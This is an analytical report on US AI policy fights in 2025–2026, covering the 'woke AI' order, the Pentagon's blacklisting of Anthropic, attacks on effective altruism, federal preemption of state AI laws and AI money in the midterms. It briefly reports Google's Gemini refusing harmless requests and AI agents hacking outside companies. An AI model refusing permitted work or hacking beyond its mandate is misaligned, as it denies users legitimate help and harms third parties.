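In Paris, Vance mocked images of a black George Washington, recalling a mistake Google had made a year earlier that had nothing to do with AI catastrophe. People use "AI safety" loosely for at least three kinds of work. Bias rules try to stop AI from treating groups of people unfairly, for instance in hiring or lending. Content moderation decides which posts or answers a company will carry. Catastrophic-risk work tries to stop AI from helping with mass killing or escaping human control. Mostly different people do each kind of work. *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025) described the fairness experts and the catastrophe researchers as two camps that often disagreed on priorities and tone. Both wanted guardrails, though, and both had lost their influence in Washington by July 2025. Their opponents increasingly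 attacked all three kinds of work as a single project of political control.

### Gemini and the charge of censorship

In February 2024 Google let its chatbot Gemini draw people. Users who asked for Vikings, popes, America's founders or German soldiers of 1943 got images of people of various races, and some found that Gemini refused to draw white people at all. Google switched the feature off within weeks. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless requests.

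The pictures were critics' best evidence that a company's ideas about diversity could make an AI system's output false. But they were evidence about only one company's product. They didn't show that any official had asked for them, and they had no bearing on whether AI could help someone build a weapon. Raghavan said that training had produced behaviour the developer didn't want, which is a small example of the problem that many safety researchers study.

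Marc Andreessen linked AI safety to censorship in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, before Gemini generated any images of people. He wrote that people who feared AI would kill everyone were frustrated because others had taken over their cause to talk about hate speech and misinformation. He still saw a common danger in both groups, and urged readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI". His evidence was an analogy with social media, where companies began by removing material that almost everyone wanted gone and then came under pressure to remove more. He expected worse from AI because he thought it would control so much of daily life.

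The analogy is a good reason to watch rules about what AI may say. It doesn't apply to a test of whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, because nerve agents are dangerous whatever the tester's politics. Andreessen again treated the two as one campaign in his manifesto four months later.

In February 2024 the House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Republican Jim Jordan, published a staff report on National Science Foundation grants to teams building tools to detect online misinformation. In a second report that December, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, the committee accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. In March 2025 Jordan wrote to 16 technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, asking for their communications with Biden's officials on the subject.

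The grants were real, and a tool that finds misinformation is useful to someone who wants to delete it, but a research grant doesn't prove that officials made a company delete anything. The committee also asked 16 companies for proof of pressure on AI developers, which it would have had less need to do if it already had that proof.

The critics had a fair point that Biden had closely tied AI safety to preventing discrimination. His AI order required test results on biological weapons and also directed agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms. Anyone who disliked the discrimination provisions could object to the whole order, and Trump revoked both parts at once.

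### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, alongside the AI Action Plan, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He began with examples, among them the Gemini pictures (without naming Google) and a chatbot that said a user shouldn't misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots, when federal agencies buy them. It sets two principles:

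- "Truth-seeking" means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- "Ideological neutrality" means that a model must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

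Nobody knows how to certify that a model is neutral, so the exception for judgments that users can see matters a lot. Trump told OMB, the White House budget office, to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing information such as test results or the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. He also told OMB to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

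OMB issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late, and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. New contracts for language models must require the vendor to follow both principles, and agencies are to amend existing contracts where practicable. A vendor must supply at least:

- its acceptable use policy, which says what customers may not do with the model;
- a model card or similar document describing the model and its limits;
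- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

Agencies can ask for more, including how the vendor trained the model and what its tests for bias found. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Vendors can meet most of these demands with paperwork, much of which safety researchers have long wanted developers to publish.

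Critics object that Trump's order itself pressures speech. Trump named one set of ideas as dogma, so suppliers know which slant could cost them money. Training a large model is expensive, so a company that adjusts its model for the government may well sell the adjusted version to everyone. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't require AIDS charities to adopt its views as a condition of funding.

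Defenders reply that any buyer may specify what it wants. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, and companies can still sell other customers whatever they like. That is a good answer to the charge that the order bans anything, but the order is still vague. No answer to a question about race and policing will look neutral to every official, so a vendor that might have to pay removal costs has a reason to guess what the current administration thinks.

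The order continues Trump's older complaint about censorship and has little in common with e/acc. A founder of the movement who wanted markets to show what AI is good for would have no obvious reason to want the White House to define neutrality.

### Sacks's case against Anthropic

In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI, David Sacks wrote on X that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held Anthropic mainly responsible for the wave of state AI bills, which he said was hurting start-ups.

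Dario Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, the California safety law his company had backed, exempted firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption weakens Sacks's case a good deal, since the law can't burden start-ups it doesn't cover. Sacks could still argue that a start-up will eventually outgrow the exemption, or that large rivals with smaller safety teams will find the rules harder to meet. But Amodei didn't invent the worry to protect Anthropic, since he had co-written a well-known paper in 2016 on accidents in AI systems, five years before the company existed.

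In November 2025 Sacks widened the accusation from one company to a network, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI catastrophe.

The claim about money is broadly sound. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest donor. It defended its work to Roytburg as thoughtful and nonpartisan.

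Sacks's other claims go well beyond the evidence:

- He called the spending "propaganda money", but Weiss-Blatt's total covers efforts to study the risk as well as to reduce it. Some of it paid for technical research, including at AI companies.
- He described a single operation. Many of the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map share donors and vocabulary, which doesn't prove that anyone coordinates them, although she does call the movement top-down.
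- He argued that the money had caused public distrust, and cited polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Two countries with such different economies and media could disagree for many reasons.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (EA), pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not extinction. If the donors had bought American opinion, it would probably look more like their own.

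### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An acceptable use policy, one of the documents OMB now requires from vendors, then set off the administration's biggest fight with an AI company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gives a mostly undisputed account in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude model since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Throughout, Anthropic's policy for military customers prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

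In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its limits but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei argued that lawmakers hadn't written surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. Anthropic also said that giving way would contradict its values.

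On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms, under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". In the same passage he rejected models with ideological "tuning", thus combining complaints about woke chatbots and limits on weapons.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Conservatives had attacked Biden's use of that law, which was only to collect reports.

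Amodei refused the government's terms on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth accused it of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even if unrelated to defence. Neither of the disputed limits concerned race, sex or what a chatbot may say.

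Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, made the formal case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, wanted an approval role in operations, and had grown "increasingly hostile" in the press. He later explained that Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call for an exception to one of the company's limits in real time. An officer could reasonably worry about that arrangement, which gives Hegseth's position a military rationale independent of accelerationism.

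Anthropic sued twice because Hegseth had acted under two laws, as Parloff explains for the legal site Lawfare. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic couldn't access or change Claude once the Pentagon had it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

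That left only the claim that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic. She concluded that officials were violating the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them. Her evidence included an email Michael sent to Amodei the day after Hegseth finalised the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close". She also held that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, it weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military AI "during an active military conflict". At a May hearing, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that AI's unpredictability was itself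 a reason for caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin later gave that point little weight because it applies to every supplier's models.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that the department "had ample support" for finding a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The two courts reasoned very differently, but their rulings are compatible. Under them, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on those systems, but it may not enforce Hegseth's wider boycott.

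Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

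The dispute is also a good test of accelerationist influence, because the people who want rapid AI development didn't unite behind the Pentagon. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists outside briefs supporting Anthropic from Dean Ball, who had written most of Trump's AI Action Plan; Roots of Progress, a group that promotes technological progress; the Cato Institute; and several technology trade associations. A fellow of the America First Policy Institute, the think tank whose staff had drafted an AI order for Trump in 2024, filed in support of the Pentagon.

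Taking a leading American model away from federal workers also slows AI adoption, which accelerationists want to speed up. Trump and Hegseth put control of a supplier ahead of that goal.

### The campaign of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, with warnings about safety, drew wide attention in Washington in September 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

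"The robots will not be taking over," Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 14 September, and he called warnings about AI a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he compared them on social media with "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. Five days later he also called the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026).

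A hoax requires someone to know the story is false, and Trump offered no evidence that Coxon, Altman or anyone else disbelieved what they were saying. They may have been wrong, but that is a different charge, and he would have needed an argument about the technology to support it. His remarks were also a poor guide to his policy, since an AI accord followed two weeks later.

That same week the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on the X account of its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who had written the memo against Anthropic in March. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

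The following week, a memo by one of Trump's outside political advisers circulated in the White House. The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families" (some effective altruists work on the welfare of farmed shrimp), and named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among those who built the EA network. Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, note that the adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without directly tying any of them to Amodei.

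Some of the underlying facts are right. Time reported, in an article Scribner cites, that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to EA. Daniela Amodei's husband once led Open Philanthropy, and Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic before they collapsed. But Open Philanthropy also reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so Anthropic isn't the only AI company that has received EA money.

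*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism (EA) to 2009 and the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, so it is wrong to call Amodei a founder of the movement. Both Amodeis deny belonging to it, but their denials don't settle much, because people can share a movement's donors and worries without using its name, as Sacks does with e/acc. It would be fair to call Anthropic adjacent to EA, but that wouldn't show whether its warnings are true.

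Effective altruists were a convenient target for Republicans. About 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey leaned left, and Bankman-Fried's fraud had already damaged the movement's reputation. Some Democrats dislike it too, including a donor invested in an AI company who told Curi and Caputo that its beliefs were "crazy". According to Forlini, critics of the campaign had a simpler explanation, that officials wanted to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

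The campaign also resembled e/acc more closely than anything else the administration had done. Verdon and Bayeslord began by mocking effective altruists online, and four years later a Pentagon account was doing the same. The practice could plausibly have spread through Sacks and his podcast. But Michael and Hegseth had their own quarrel with Anthropic, and the memo's complaints about foreigners, abortion and veganism come from the American culture war. Verdon's notes also give no reason to object to rights for digital minds.

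The public seems unpersuaded. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and hostility to AI appeared to have grown since the campaign began.

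## The attempt to override state AI laws and the Republican revolt against it

Because Biden had left so little federal AI regulation to remove, the industry had more to fear from the states. Accelerationists wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, an approach lawyers call preemption. Republican leaders in Congress tried this twice in 2025, but other Republicans helped stop them both times. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute supporting it.

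### How preemption works and why accelerationists wanted it

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can pass a statute that expressly bars states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find that federal law preempts state law even if Congress never said so, for instance when nobody could obey both. Either way, a judge needs some federal law to rely on, usually a statute or a regulation that an agency made under one.

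AI developers care about state laws because they mostly sell the same model everywhere. If California requires a safety test, a company will probably run it once and sell the tested model in all fifty states, since a separate model for California would cost too much. One large state's legislature can therefore set something close to national policy. Accelerationists had allies in the White House from January 2025, but those allies had no say over what the California and New York legislatures passed. Supporters of federal preemption also argued that start-ups can't afford the lawyers needed to comply with fifty sets of rules. This is a fair worry about state laws in general, but it is weaker when a law exempts small companies.

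Verdon valued variance in his 2022 notes, and fifty states trying different rules would produce plenty of it, so the notes support preemption less than one might expect. An accelerationist could reply that companies everywhere end up following the strictest large state's rules, so state regulation reduces the variety of products that reach the market. That argument holds for frontier models but is weaker for local uses of AI such as tenant screening, where a company can follow different rules in different places.

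Much of the disagreement was about what would replace the state laws. Most of the early AI proposals would have removed them without adding a federal equivalent. In aircraft safety, by contrast, federal law displaces most state rules, but a federal agency also certifies the aircraft.

### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation into the budget bill that carried most of Trump's agenda. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or automated decision systems, with exceptions such as laws that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, then said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

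A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But each provision of a budget bill must concern federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him that exempted some laws protecting children and performers. She abandoned the deal a day later, saying the provision could still let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

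On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to strike the provision once his deal had collapsed and he was going to lose. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republican defectors were enough to defeat it.

By November, Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly asked for a single federal standard, in that bill or a separate one. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defence bill was the wrong place for the measure, and the final text left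 it out.

This second attempt failed without a vote, so there is no record of how many lawmakers opposed it. A defence bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters had to win over Democrats as well as doubters in their own party.

### Why Republicans objected

The Republican opponents agreed on little except that they disliked the moratorium. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, attacked preemption on his *War Room* podcast as a gift to technology billionaires, whom he regards as enemies of the working-class voters who elected Trump. He also fears that AI will take those voters' jobs and that its builders want to replace human beings, a description that nearly fits Verdon, who is a post-humanist.

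Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri shares the worry about jobs and has focused on children. In October 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Hawley wants stricter federal rules as well as state ones, so his objection to overriding state laws isn't mainly about states' rights.

Senator Marsha Blackburn represents Tennessee, home to Nashville's music industry. In 2024 the state passed a law against using AI to copy a performer's voice without permission, and the moratorium put that law at risk. She did not object to preemption in principle, and in December 2025 she proposed a federal law that would override state AI laws while adding protections for children and creators.

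In June 2025, seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium, which would have limited their own powers. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, led the group. Ron DeSantis of Florida called preemption a subsidy to Big Tech and said it would stop states from protecting children and dealing with data centers' use of electricity and water.

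These differences meant that no compromise could satisfy everyone. A bill with strong federal protections might win Blackburn's vote, but it would still take power from governors.

Republican voters were closer to Hawley than to Sacks. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. This is good evidence that Republicans disliked having no rules. But Gallup didn't ask whether Washington or the states should write them, so the survey is weak evidence that Republicans would reject a substantive national standard.

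### The order of 11 December 2025

Four days after congressional leaders released a defence bill without preemption, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. In the text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he gave three complaints about state AI laws. They create a "patchwork" that is hard on start-ups, they force companies to build ideological bias into models, and they sometimes regulate business outside the state's borders. He then gave officials a series of tasks:

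- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to leftover money from BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband connections.
- Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with such laws unless those states agreed not to enforce them while they received the money.
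- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI alter "truthful outputs".
- David Sacks and Michael Kratsios were to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

None of this repealed any state AI law. Such a law stays in force until the state changes it, a court blocks it or valid federal law displaces it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. On the right, DeSantis made the same point, and Bannon called the order unenforceable. Trump himself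 conceded limits to his power when he asked for the funding cuts only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" and said that his administration had to act with Congress.

His legal theories had weaknesses too. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. A state AI law therefore isn't invalid merely because it changes what a company does elsewhere. An FTC policy statement only explains how the agency reads a statute, and judges can read the statute differently. Agencies need permission from Congress to attach new conditions to grants, and a state that loses money can sue.

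But threats can work without a court victory. A governor who expects broadband money may ask legislators to wait a year, and a small state may not want to pay for a lawsuit against the Justice Department.

The agencies were slow to act on the order. Commerce was supposed to publish its list by 11 March 2026 but had not done so seven weeks later, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). The delay also held up the FCC, whose time limit would start only when the list was published. The FTC missed the same March deadline and voted on 1 July to seek public comment on a draft statement.

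The order is better evidence of the investors' influence than most of what Trump did on AI in 2025. His allies were split, with Sacks and his circle on one side and Bannon, Hawley and many governors on the other, and Trump sided with Sacks five months after the Senate's vote. He also told officials to consult Sacks at almost every stage. Still, Trump's reasons were the race with foreign adversaries and his old complaint about bias, and these could have led him to want a single standard even without Sacks's influence.

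### xAI's suit against Colorado

The Justice Department's first challenge to a state AI law shows how these reasons fared in court. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which legislators passed in May 2024, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a mortgage or a college place. It had nothing to do with AI catastrophe.

Companies that built or used such systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Builders had to disclose how they trained a system and its risks of discrimination. Companies using it had to assess its effects and tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them.

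Colorado's law covered unintended as well as deliberate discrimination. For example, a lender's model might not use race but give lower scores to applicants from certain ZIP codes, and so reject more black applicants than white ones with the same finances. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The law would have required both the lender and the model's developer to look for such effects and guard against them.

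On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law before it took effect on 30 June. According to Cooper and colleagues, xAI argued that the law forced companies to speak, regulated business outside the state, was too vague to follow, and violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case. It had never before intervened against a state's regulation of AI, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

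The department took up only the equal protection claim. It argued that a company afraid of liability for disparate impact would have to adjust its model's outputs by race or sex, and that doing so is itself discrimination. It also argued that the law let companies discriminate on purpose, because it exempted systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The first argument depends on what "reasonable care" requires. A developer who raised some applicants' scores because of their race would have a serious legal problem, but the lender in the example could instead stop using postcodes or check whether they predict repayment. American courts have also accepted disparate-impact claims about hiring since 1971, so a broad ruling for the department could have affected civil rights law far beyond AI.

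The administration had reason to want that, since in April 2025 Trump had told agencies to stop relying on disparate impact wherever the law allowed. In the Justice Department's announcement (2026), Harmeet Dhillon, the head of its Civil Rights Division, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Her colleague Brett Shumate did talk about winning the AI race. But as Cooper and colleagues noticed, the department did not mention interstate business in its complaint, so it left out the accelerationists' main argument for preemption. The administration would have had reason to bring the case even without any influence from e/acc.

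Colorado offered little resistance. Its attorney general, the Democrat Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the department in asking for a pause, and said he did not intend to enforce the law until he had finished writing rules for it, according to StateScoop. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that on 27 April a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

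No court had ruled on the original law by then, but the administration still got much of what it wanted. The lawsuit added pressure, but the state's leaders were already looking to change the law. Polis and Weiser had both criticised it, and legislators had postponed it.

In July the FTC used Colorado's law as its main example of a state law that federal rules might override, although the state had replaced that law two months earlier, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law.

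In August the department then filed in support of xAI in a less sympathetic case, the company's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Trump's order had told Sacks and Kratsios to leave child safety laws out of their preemption bill, but it put no such limit on the department's lawsuits. Republicans like Blackburn had opposed the moratorium to protect children and performers, and Minnesota's law was the kind they wanted states to be able to pass.

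By November the Justice Department also had another task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil cases over the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### The laws that states passed anyway

Other states kept legislating on frontier models. California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's ban on releasing dangerous models and relied on disclosure instead. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. The law took effect in January 2026.

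New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act less than two weeks after Trump's order. From 1 January 2027, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

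Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. An audit is a stricter requirement than a published framework because an outsider checks whether the company does what it promised.

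Trump's threats therefore didn't stop two large Democratic states from regulating frontier AI. The three laws also weaken his complaint about "50 discordant" standards, since they resemble one another and exempt the start-ups he said he was protecting. They do differ in some details. For example, California gives companies five times as long as New York does to report an incident.

### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

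On 20 March 2026, six days before Sacks stepped down as czar, the White House (2026) sent Congress the recommendations Trump had ordered. It asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their control over where data centers go, and their rules for their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, to restrict the use of AI for activities that are legal without it, or to penalize developers when other people use their models to break the law.

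The first of those bans would cover most of what California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers. The White House offered little to replace those requirements. It wanted national security agencies to have the technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for possible dangers, but it asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI.

The framework made some concessions to Republicans on Blackburn's and DeSantis's side of the party. It called for parental controls, protection against sexual exploitation and self-harm, and keeping the cost of data centers off household electricity bills. EPIC still called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

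The most serious attempt at a compromise in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft of 4 June 2026 would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The 269-page draft also included audits of leading developers twice a year (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered substantive federal regulation in exchange for limiting state laws. Unions and consumer groups still objected, and a safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year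 preemption of state laws* (2026)).

The two representatives' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect minors and regulate the companies and people who use AI.

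By September some members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI, according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), but they had not agreed on how. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation.

After the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan moved further from the industry's position. On 19 November she called for "floor preemption", under which federal rules would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. For example, if Congress required incidents to be reported within seven days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one. Somebody would have to decide which law is stricter when two laws protect people in different ways. Accelerationists would lose most of what they want from preemption, because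 the strictest large state could still set the national standard.

As of early December 2026, the federal government had an executive order, a set of recommendations and a proposed FTC statement. Broadband Breakfast noted that none of them was a statute.

### The money in the 2026 elections

The industry tried to elect a friendlier Congress after failing to get preemption. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million to push for light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The a16z founders, Andreessen and Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. Most of Andreessen and Horowitz's political money in 2024 had gone to crypto, so AI had become a much higher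 priority for them.

Public First, its main opponent, wanted binding safety rules and supported candidates of both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm (Gage 2026, *The AI factions*). Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against the AI industry's political power and tried to make it embarrassing for candidates to take the industry's money.

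Groups that wanted more regulation outspent Leading the Future's side. Gage counts $44.4 million from those groups and $27.9 million from the industry's super PACs. Another tracker, which Stan cites, puts the total at $79 million. Innovation Council Action, which Sacks endorsed, had planned to spend more than $100 million by itself. Gage's figure for the whole industry side is far below that, so most of the planned money either went unspent or went to activities that a count of super PAC spending leaves out, such as a nonprofit's issue advertising.

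The most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. The industry-backed Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

In November's competitive races, the network spent the most in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans it backed in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost, and nearly all of its wins were in safe seats. The network ended the election with just over $20 million. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

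The Democrats Public First backed won, including Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law and will now go to Washington. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. By Gage's count, the two smaller groups campaigned against eleven candidates, all of whom lost. That count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, so the actual number is ten.

These records are weak evidence because the Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so almost any group that had opposed Republicans would look successful. Public First's losses are useful because, if voters had been choosing candidates for their views on AI, the Republicans it backed should have done better than other Republicans. There is little sign in Gage's list that they did.

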